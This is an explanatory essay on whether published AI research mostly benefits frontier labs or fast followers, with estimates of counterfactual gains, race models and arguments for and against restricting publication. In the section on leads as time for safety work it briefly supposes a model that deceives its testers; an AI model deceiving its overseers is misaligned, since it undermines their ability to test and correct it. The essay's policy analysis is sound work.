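# Who gains from published AI research: frontier leaders or fast followers

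## Leaders, followers and what a publication passes on

Research on how to build AI models spreads through papers, code and downloadable models, and competing companies are among its readers. A few are well ahead and may have found a result long before anyone publishes it. Others trail them by months and build largely on published work. People who study AI governance disagree about whether publication helps the leaders or the followers more. Which group gains more affects how fast the most capable systems improve and how many developers can build something close to them.

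Suppose a university researcher has found a way to train a language model with a third less computation and must decide whether to post her paper. She suspects that the leading companies have used the same method for a year, but she can't check because they no longer say much about how they work. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* that top AI firms were asking employees to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers.

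If her suspicion is right, the leading companies learn almost nothing from the paper, while any company that lacked the method can now train the same model for less, or a better one for the same money. If she is wrong, the leaders also get the saving, on far larger budgets. She needs to estimate the paper's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if she publishes and what happens if she doesn't.

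Something similar to her case happened in 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published two changes to the internal design of language models and then used both in its model Kimi K3. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot said that these changes, along with a sparser design and better training and data recipes, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous model. That figure covers all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much the two published ones would help a competitor. Moonshot also borrows from others. Its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an adaptation of Muon, an existing method for adjusting a model during training so that it learns more from each piece of text.

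### Who reads the paper

A frontier leader is a developer whose best models, released or internal, are at or near the highest capability anywhere. In December 2026, the frontier leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though their order depends on the test. In a mid-November article on OpenAI's newest models, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance.

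Google's place is less secure. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of its index in October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model was eight points below the leader. Three weeks later, a newer Google model scored slightly higher than that October leader. The words "or internal" in the definition matter because all such rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a better model or method for months before anyone else sees it.

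A fast follower is a developer that trails the leaders by months and advances largely by reproducing what they have shown to work. Some followers are closed: they sell access to a model but keep its weights, the numbers it learns in training, private. Open-weight developers publish theirs, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models, compared with a far more crowded open-weight field.

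Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, compares Kimi with Chinese rivals including DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi. Outside China, Mistral in France and the chipmaker Nvidia also make open-weight models, and Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with some of them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

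"Chinese developer" and "open-weight developer" mostly refer to the same companies, but the overlap is imperfect and changes over time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes several companies shifting between open and closed models. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek succeeded with an open one, while Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases. Meta's chief executive published an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly preparing a closed one, with open versions to follow "eventually". Epoch AI instead sorts developers by compute, meaning the processing power available to them for training, experiments and running models. By this measure, most Chinese and open-weight developers are "compute-poor", with roughly a tenth of what the leaders have.

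Academics and small firms make up the rest of the readership. Few of them can train a large model from scratch. Staff at Stanford told Albergotti that researchers there often lacked the compute for a doctoral thesis. The exceptions include the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, whose report *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models, the largest with about 375 billion parameters (weights). Epoch AI observes that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature, so published ideas can pass from smaller groups to the leaders as well as the other way round.

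### How developers train a language model

Training starts with a network whose parameters are random numbers. In pretraining, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. The K2 Team pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes most of the compute, and a failed run is expensive, so the team used small experiments to make the main decisions beforehand.

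A technique here is any repeatable choice that makes the resulting model better or cheaper to produce, such as a new network layout, a different rule for adjusting the parameters, or a different mixture of training text. Pretraining compute is the largest expense, so a technique that reduces it by a third cuts that expense by a third.

Pretraining produces a base model. It has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it is poor at doing what a user asks because it has learned only to continue text. Developers therefore add a stage called post-training. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers.

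Writing good examples for every situation is hard, and people find it easier to judge answers than to write them. So the developer has the model produce several answers to the same request and asks people which they prefer. These judgements form a preference dataset, which the developer uses to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would choose and express that prediction as a score. The first model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that companies repeat it with fresh data and updated reward models. Developers can also replace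 the human judges with another language model, which is cheaper, though its biases may carry over.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a reward model when a program can check the answer. The program compares the answer to an arithmetic problem with the known solution, or runs tests on a piece of software, and rewards the model if it succeeds. Much of the recent work on reasoning and on agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) uses this method. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, such projects often don't use human preferences at all.

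The guide also stresses that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already sometimes does. It gives the example of a model that was supposed to learn to search for information. Its search queries were malformed, so every attempt failed the format check in the same way and the reward stayed flat, although nothing was wrong with the reward rule. The model began to learn once supervised fine-tuning had taught it to write a valid query, because some attempts then received higher rewards than others.

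### What a publication can contain

The researcher with the cheaper training method can release any of the following, listed from least to most directly usable.

1. News that something works. A competitor that knows a result is possible can put people and money into finding it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed once one had. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. They could also use o1 and study its answers, so the news alone does not account for their speed.

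2. The idea. A paper states the principle and usually the equations. Google's *Attention Is All You Need* set out the transformer, the network design on which OpenAI built its GPT models.

3. Implementation details, meaning the settings, recipes and engineering choices that make an idea work in practice. These can decide the outcome. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, cites a guide that lists 37 of them for a single reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, and an earlier study which found that such choices explained much of PPO's reported advantage over a rival.

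4. Code. A reader can run it, adapt it or, best of all, find it already built into the shared software that many developers train with. Pan traced seven such software frameworks. A method called GSPO reached one of them three days after its paper appeared, and all seven include it today. It was a rare success: of 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general method, 37 reached any of the seven. Even for those, Pan can show only that users had the method to hand, since the records do not reveal how many switched it on.

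5. Data, which may be text for pretraining, example answers or a preference dataset. Human judgements cost money and time, and a reader who downloads them avoids both. Developers rarely share what they trained on. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. The K2 Team is unusual in having released 21.6 terabytes of training data together with the software that produced it.

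6. Trained weights. These work on the day they arrive, whether or not the recipient understands how anyone made them. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the makers of a coding model took Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on code, which spared them the cost of pretraining a model of their own. A reward model is also a set of weights, and whoever downloads one has a ready-made judge for training other models.

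A release of weights need not include anything higher up the list. Pan found that the report on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave no detail about which reinforcement learning methods were used to train it. Moonshot released more with Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes how the company published a technical report with the weights, and some of the software it uses to run large models efficiently. Moonshot had commercial reasons to do so. Three days after unveiling K3, it ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggests that free weights let the model spread on other organisations' machines.

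Different readers gain most from different published items, even when one item is the easiest to use. A small firm may gain more from one set of weights than from many papers. A frontier leader already has a better model, so it has little use for a follower's weights, but it might still learn something from the idea behind them. A follower that wants to train its own next model can start from the weights, but it cannot learn from them how to choose the data or keep a long training run stable.

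### Why safety research raises the same question

A method for cheaper training is openly about capability. Safety research aims at models that do what people intend and avoid causing harm, but publishing it can also pass on capability, as it did with RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, presents RLHF as the standard framework for aligning language models with human values. The same procedure made the models far better products. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that when OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT in 2022, people preferred the result to much larger base models at following instructions. Training on human preferences helps with both safety and sales because a base model that ignores half of a request is hard to control and hard to sell.

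Developers have since used the tools for purposes that have little to do with safety. Long training on extended tasks made the K2 Team's small models prone to endless loops of repetition. The team fixed this with a short round of preference training on pairs of answers drawn from those loops.

This makes it hard to decide what to publish by category. In 2024 Anthropic told Albergotti that it was committed to publishing all its safety research but withheld findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. Such a policy works for results that clearly belong to one category, but a reward model that favours accurate, cooperative answers belongs to both. A follower that downloads it can use it to make an assistant more trustworthy, more useful and easier to sell.

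## Estimating a paper's effect on each recipient

A single number can't describe how much a paper sped up AI, because papers with the same average effect can help different developers. In a field of three leaders and nine followers, a paper that gives each leader a technique three months early, and followers nothing, has an average effect of 0.75 months per developer. A paper that gives each follower a technique one month early, and leaders nothing, has the same average effect. The first paper may bring forward the most capable systems anywhere, while the second moves nine developers closer to the best systems without improving those systems.

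The average also depends on how the analyst weights developers. If each leader has ten times a follower's compute, weighting by compute changes the two averages to 2.3 months and 0.23 months.

### A formula for one recipient

A separate estimate for each recipient avoids this. A rough one needs three quantities:

- a, the chance that the recipient already holds the result;
- d, the number of months until it would get the result anyway, if it lacks it now;
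- r, the number of months it needs to put the published version to use.

Then:

expected months of earlier possession = (1 − a) × max(0, d − r)

A recipient that already has the result gains nothing, so we multiply by 1 − a. A recipient that lacks the result starts using it in month r instead of month d. The max(0, …) sets the gain to zero for developers that would find the technique sooner than they could implement it from the paper. For example, a company two months from finding the technique gains nothing from a paper that takes three months to implement.

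The inputs below are invented, to illustrate the method.

| Recipient | a | d | r | Expected months of earlier possession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.8 | 4 | 1 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Follower | 0.1 | 9 | 2 | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 |

The follower gains about ten times as much as the leader. Most, but not all, of the difference comes from a. Even a leader that certainly lacked the technique would gain only three months, because it would have found the technique in four months without the paper. The leader would gain as much as the follower only if it lacked the technique and was more than seven months from getting it.

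Outsiders can seldom check a because leading companies now keep so much of their work private. Estimating d means judging how replaceable the paper is by considering every other route to the result: the recipient's own research, someone else's paper, a new employee who knows the method, or a rival's product that reveals it. The leaders' d may be shrinking. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, predicts that frontier models will do more and more AI research themselves, which would help the companies that own those models find things sooner. The value of r depends on the recipient's staff, whether the paper comes with code, and timing, since a developer halfway through a long pretraining run may have to wait for the next one.

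When d is uncertain, it is better to average the gains for each possible value of d than to calculate the gain from the average d. Suppose a leader that lacks the technique is equally likely to find it tomorrow or in eight months. It gains nothing in the first case and seven months in the second, so its expected gain is 3.5 months. Using its average wait of about four months would give a gain of only three.

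### Having a technique earlier and being further ahead

The lead a developer gains from getting a technique six months early depends on how much compute the technique saves, and may not be six months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the usual measure, effective compute, which is the compute a developer uses multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a technique cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of 1.2, the developer's effective compute rises by the same factor.

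We can convert that into months by comparing it with how fast effective compute grows anyway. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, the technique is worth 12 × ln 1.2 / ln 4, or about 1.6 months of progress. The university researcher's method from the earlier example cuts training compute by a third, which is a factor of 1.5, so it is worth about 3.5 months.

The advantage lasts only until the developer would have had the technique anyway. If the follower in the table lacks the technique, the paper puts it 1.6 months ahead of where it would otherwise have been from month two to month nine, after which the gain ends. If it started three months behind a leader that already used the technique, it would be about 1.4 months behind during that time and three months behind again afterwards. It may still keep some benefits from that period, such as customers or the results of extra experiments.

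Fourfold growth is probably too slow for a leader. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, not counting efficiency gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study in which efficiency improved roughly two- to sixfold a year. Together these imply that effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year, so the 1.2-fold saving is worth 0.6 to 1 month.

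The efficiency figures are uncertain. One estimate collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8, based on the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed test score. The rate may be much higher for developers catching up to a capability that already exists. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares the most compute-efficient models at each level of capability from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16- to 60-fold a year. At that rate, a 1.2-fold saving equals two or three weeks of progress. If a developer is short of chips and its effective compute only doubles each year, the same saving equals more than three months.

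### How a follower's gain can reach the frontier

The analysis so far covers only how the follower's gain changes the follower's own position. That gain can also change how fast the best systems improve, even if the leaders learn nothing from the paper.

One way is competitive pressure. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) described as on a par with OpenAI's o1 at problem solving. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded in a post reproduced in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*: "we will pull up some releases." An earlier release gives the public a finished model sooner, but the frontier itself moves faster only if the leader also does more research or starts training its next model earlier, which requires spare money, staff or compute.

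Competitive pressure can do harm even if it doesn't speed up AI development. Anthropic argues that if Chinese developers are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pushed to release models without prudent safety measures. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it would benefit from the export controls the same paper recommends, but Altman's post shows that leaders do react to a close rival.

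*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how each company decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, while the company bears only part of the added risk of catastrophe. In the model, each company spends 11% of its compute on this research when two companies are racing, 50% when there are three, and 95% when there are four. Speed changes less than spending does, with the time from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field falling from 27.7 months to 18 and then to 14.6.

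These numbers illustrate a mechanism, since Gan set the value of a head start so that three companies would spend 50% and gave every company the same compute. A follower with a tenth of a leader's compute is a much weaker fourth competitor, so a paper would have to do far more than save it 1.6 months to have the same effect as adding a company to the race. Publication can also slow everyone down in the model. If every company published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead and the incentive to race would disappear. One paper would not come close to creating that situation when the leaders keep most of their findings private.

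A follower could also move the frontier by overtaking the leader, and this is harder than catching up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. It therefore slows as the follower approaches and stops when the two draw level, so copying alone never carries a follower past the leader. If the leader advances faster than the follower's own research, the gap settles at:

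(leader's speed − speed of the follower's own research) ÷ share of the gap that diffusion closes each month

Doubling diffusion halves the gap between the leader and the follower, but it cannot put the follower ahead. The follower can overtake only if the leader progresses more slowly than the follower does through its own research. In Gan's illustrative case, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. The leader could cut capability research from 50% of its compute to just under 1% and still stay ahead.

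Gan's diffusion term covers only what the leader knows. A university paper could contain a technique the leader lacks, and a follower that adopted it first might get ahead if the technique was worth more than the existing gap and the leader was slow to copy it. There is little sign of this so far in overall capability. By Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months. But followers do sometimes overtake the leader in a single skill. ANI's *China's Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3, Closing AI Gap with US Rivals* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked first on a front-end web coding leaderboard, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Such a lead speeds up the frontier only if it helps someone build better models.

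The remaining way a paper can help the leaders is through what followers later discover. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models fields in which people keep improving on the best solution so far. Disclosure can speed up progress at the frontier because more people can refine the current best solution, whereas outsiders in a closed field have to beat a solution they can't see. The leaders benefit only if a follower uses the paper to discover something they don't already have and the discovery reaches them. Applying the formula again, with the follower's discovery as the publication and the leader as the recipient, gives the size of this effect.

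Findings do travel in that direction. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that DeepSeek had done "a number of novel things" that Meta was still digesting. Futurism reported that Meta hoped to use some of them in its own systems. Nobody has shown how much time this saved Meta, which was itself behind the best American companies. Developers with less compute may make few such discoveries because, according to Anthropic, finding better algorithms takes many experiments, and experiments take compute. Moonshot's two published design changes show that these developers can still make some.

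### When "already has it" is too simple

Leaders know different things, but the table treats them as one company that either has the technique or doesn't. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a company may keep an innovation secret, or may find one that works only with its own combination of models and hardware. If three leaders each independently have an 80% chance of having a technique, there is only a 51% chance that all three have it. The chances probably aren't independent, since staff take ideas with them when they move between companies, but each leader still needs its own value of *a*.

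A paper's effect also depends on which leading company lacks the technique. If the company in front learns something new, the frontier can advance. If the third-placed company learns something the front-runner already uses, the gap between them narrows, and the paper can affect the frontier only through competitive pressure.

A company can also have an idea without having tested it at scale, and small tests can badly understate an idea's value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern language models with LSTMs, an older network design. At small scale, all the improvements it tested together raised efficiency about eightfold. After accounting for improvements whose benefits grow with scale, it estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. A leader that tried an idea on a small model and shelved it may therefore have missed most of the idea's value.

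Splitting a into two parts accounts for this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the leader already uses the technique, a 30% chance that it has the idea but would not test it properly for another three months, and a 20% chance that it does not have the idea. A paper with convincing large-scale results lets the leader start using the technique after one month. The expected gain is 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.2 months, twice the figure in the table. Few academics can produce such results, so this larger estimate mostly applies to papers from companies.

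Publication can also confirm a hunch. A developer has more ideas than it can test, and someone else's success can lead it to test one of them sooner. The developer gains a week if it had planned the test for next week, but it might gain a year if the idea was near the bottom of its list. Followers can run fewer large tests than leaders, so confirmation often saves them more time.

### Would ignoring these effects speed up AI by less than 1%?

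One estimate suggests that all this matters little for safety research. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, made it on the forum LessWrong in the discussion of *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, soon after ChatGPT's release. He expected that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about speeding up capabilities, they would accelerate overall progress by less than 1%.

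Adding 10% more people to capabilities work would speed it up by perhaps 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and so much depends on compute. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed up capabilities work, so their effect should be smaller. For it to be below 1%, their work has to be less than a third as useful for capabilities as capabilities research is.

The 3% is a judgement, but an assumption about compute instead of people gives a figure of the same order. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, so 10% more compute would add about 5%. The one-third is harder to defend as a general rule. It may be far too high for a study of how models deceive their users, and too low for a training method that every developer later adopts.

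An average can also miss the rare result that matters most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the change from LSTMs to the transformer. If progress is that concentrated, most safety papers could have no effect on capabilities while one has a large effect. Christiano called the estimate a rough argument and said people should look at the facts of each case.

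Critics raise the case of RLHF. Another participant in the discussion argued that OpenAI's alignment team, through its work on InstructGPT, made ChatGPT arrive far earlier, which pushed Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into the field. Christiano replied that the excitement came from OpenAI's decision to offer ChatGPT free to the public. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research with almost no publicity. On this view, the published method had little effect compared with the product launch.

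Christiano has also argued that RLHF added little at the time, since imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would increasingly have developed it anyway. In the formula, this would mean a small saving and a short d. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* disputes that d was short. Few machine-learning researchers work at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT the market put little pressure on them, so even an easy idea could have gone unused for some time. Both sides are guessing about what would have happened without the publication, but the critics have the better case on d, because even an idea that looks obvious in hindsight needs somebody with the time and compute to try it.

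Even if Christiano is right about the total, his 1% is a figure for overall progress, and individual recipients may gain more or less. If leaders gained 1%, which is less than four days a year, and followers gained about ten times as much, as in the invented example, safety publications would bring followers forward by more than five weeks a year.

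## The view that publication mainly helps followers

In the invented example, a follower gained about ten times as much as a leader from the same paper. Some people think real papers often work this way, and want researchers to publish less as a result. Their strongest case has four premises:

1. The leaders usually have the result already.
2. The followers usually lack it and would not find it soon.
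3. The followers can use it once it is public.
4. A smaller gap between leaders and followers makes a catastrophe more likely.

If a published result is new to the leaders too, both sides may gain, and the gap between them may not shrink. Epoch AI points out that when a technique helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold.

Followers whose staff can apply a paper within weeks might well have found the technique themselves. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that Chinese laboratories do serious research of their own. The efficiency of DeepSeek's R1, for example, came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, not from copying American models. Fedasiuk is writing about distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and concludes that stopping it would slow Chinese progress without ending it. The case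 against publishing is therefore strongest when a follower has skilled staff but too few chips to discover the technique through its own experiments.

### A lead as time for safety work

The main reason for thinking that a smaller gap is harmful is that it gives the leader less time to investigate problems before releasing a model. Suppose a leader finishes a model and discovers that it sometimes deceives the people testing it. If the nearest rival is a year behind, the leader can spend months looking for the cause and still be ahead, but if the rival is only a month behind, the leader has to release the model soon or lose its place.

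Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates about a year, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Both estimates are longer than the three months by which the best open-weight model now trails. Catching up could take longer than the current gap suggests because a leader that pauses also stops producing models for others to copy.

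The harm from losing part of a lead depends on how long the safety work takes. Suppose nobody knows, and any duration up to 24 months is equally likely. A leader with a six-month lead then has a 25% chance of finishing in time. If a paper brings a rival 1.6 months closer, as a 1.2-fold compute saving did in the earlier example, the chance falls to 18%. If the leader knew the work would take two months, or three years, the paper would make no difference.

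The calculation assumes that the leader would use its lead for safety research and that the research would succeed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the lead as a deadline for a company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. In that model, extra time is valuable only if safety research uses it to reduce risk, and nobody knows how productive that research would be. If it is very productive, even a short delay adds a lot of safety. The less productive it is, the less safety a lead of any length adds, and the less damage a paper does by shortening that lead.

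### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up to win a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can make up ground by taking fewer precautions.

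The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team is ahead of the second by a gap of Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its own safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety that still keeps the second team from competing:

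leader's safety = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With enmity at 1 and a gap of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If a paper lets the second team close half the gap, the chance of disaster rises to 70%. The second team still loses, and all the added danger comes from the leader, which takes fewer precautions to stay ahead.

In the model, a paper that raises both teams' capability equally has no effect on the risk. One that helps only the leader lowers it, because the gap widens and the model leaves out how soon the AI arrives. That is a serious omission for anyone who thinks the world needs more time to prepare.

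Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

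When teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut precautions and strong ones mostly don't, so risk is high only if every team is weak. When teams also know one another's capability, even a very strong leader cuts precautions if its rival is close. Benchmark scores reveal how capable each team is, but a paper on a training method mostly doesn't. An argument against publishing methods therefore has to rest on the capability gap between teams, not on the result that knowing rivals' capability raises risk.

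When everyone's capability is known, the leader's choice also depends only on the gap to its nearest rival. Anthropic's nearest rival is OpenAI, so a paper that moved Moonshot from three months behind to two would not change Anthropic's choice. Critics of publication can answer that the American leaders might agree to slow down, or their government might make them. The relevant gap would then be to the nearest developer not bound by the slowdown. Scher and colleagues apply this reasoning to countries, and expect that even a joint American and Chinese halt would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless the two enforced it globally.

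Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries. In their model, safety is the gap divided by enmity, so a disclosure that halves the gap must also halve enmity to leave the risk unchanged.

### Openness near the end of the race

Four years later, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considered what would happen if developers promptly released their code and findings. Leaders that publish their own work already have the results, so his argument depends mostly on followers being able to use what they read. If everyone has the same algorithms, teams differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them will be near the front when someone is about to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

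In such a close race, a leader may be unable to pause. Bostrom imagines a case where making an AI controllable takes six more months after the rest of it works. A team that does this work may lose its lead to one that doesn't, and the more teams there are near the front, the more likely one will go ahead without safeguards. A leader may also be unable to accept a safe system that performs worse, such as one that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe version.

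Bostrom thought these effects mattered more than any general speed-up, which he expected to be modest for small increases in openness. He allowed that early openness might do little harm, because findings published long before the final stage would probably have spread by then anyway. A developer could publish at first and stop later, but it won't convince anyone that it will share the benefits of advanced AI if it can reverse its policy. It is harder to count current research as early now that Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028.

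He was much more in favour of sharing safety techniques, as long as this did not reveal too much else. RLHF shows how hard it can be to meet that condition.

### Closed networks and publication bans

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worries instead that interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, could significantly advance the frontier. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, a 2023 post, he supports the research but argues that researchers should keep such findings private. He proposes a network across organisations whose members would share findings freely with one another and commit to not using them to advance capabilities.

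Soares did not think the field was close to such findings, and he accepted that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected the field to stumble on serious capability improvements before it learned enough to make AI safe, so at some point researchers would have to keep their work private. He considered it much more important to close research that is openly about capabilities.

One reader replied that interpretability depends on software tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, report problems and make small changes. This reader would accept capabilities being six months further along in five years if everyone could then look inside their models. The reply is persuasive about tools, but less so about a single insight that a company could apply to its next training run. Another reader pointed out that if worried researchers hold back, less worried people may build the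 fastest-improving systems.

Some alignment researchers want people to stop posting ideas about AI in public, including ideas about safety. They reason that far more people are trying to build powerful AI than to make it safe, so an idea useful for both will mostly help the builders. They even worry about repeating known ideas, since this draws attention to them. But safety researchers who follow this advice can no longer learn much from one another.

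Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, would go further and make it illegal to publish new AI algorithms, as they propose in *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They fear that more efficient methods will eventually let people train powerful AI on consumer hardware, which would make a ban on superintelligence very hard to enforce. They guess that outlawing publication would deter 99.9% of people, leaving police and intelligence agencies to deal with the rest.

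The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, restricts algorithm research for a similar reason. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, but better algorithms would let developers achieve more and more below that limit. The size of the leader's advantage matters little to these writers because they think superintelligence built with anything like current methods would be catastrophic whoever built it. Their case depends on other people being able to use the published method.

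### The national-security version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, relied on all four premises in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances and that almost all progress on frontier algorithms now happened inside them. He thought their secrets could easily be worth a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute by the time someone built AI that could do most mental work as well as people. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that is one to two years of progress.

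Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one or two years over China would leave a reasonable margin for safety, but a lead of one or two months would leave none. He compared the situation to 1939 and 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish work on nuclear fission in case Nazi Germany used it. Niels Bohr objected that secrecy must never enter physics.

His main concern was theft and careless talk, although publishing a paper can reveal a secret just as thoroughly. By his account, restricting publication would have added little, because the laboratories with the most valuable secrets had already stopped publishing them. He also expected the best American companies to pull far ahead of open models if they kept those secrets. The gap of about three months in December 2026 is much smaller than he expected in that case, but it doesn't show whether the secrets leaked or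 the followers made their own discoveries.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) applies this argument directly to publication, suggesting that governments and developers may need to restrict what people can publish, especially about high-risk algorithms. Anthropic wants democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly because it thinks a large lead would give the United States more influence over AI safety in China. Its position assumes that a small gap is dangerous, but the remedies it proposes are tighter chip controls and action against distillation.

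*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that American companies often justify racing ahead by the need to beat China, but a successful hack would erase the lead they could use to work on safety. In July the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. If a foreign government can do the same, withholding papers protects a company's lead much less than it seems to.

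### If the leaders already have the result

If the leaders already have a paper's result, they learn nothing from the paper, so it does not directly speed up the frontier. This is a problem for some critics of publication, because any harm then has to come through the followers, who may provoke a reaction from the leaders or build something dangerous themselves.

Critics of publication should therefore respond in opposite ways to the same fact about the leaders. If Soares learned that every leading company had used a technique for a year, he would have less reason to keep it private, because he worries that they will learn something new. Aschenbrenner would have more reason to keep it private, because publishing it would give away an advantage.

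When nobody is sure what the leaders have, a critic can count the harm through both leaders and followers, but must then decide how the two compare. Even with the tenfold difference in the invented example, most of the expected harm comes through the leader if a month of progress at the frontier is more than about ten times as harmful as a month gained by a follower. Someone who mainly fears the early arrival of superintelligence could reasonably believe it is.

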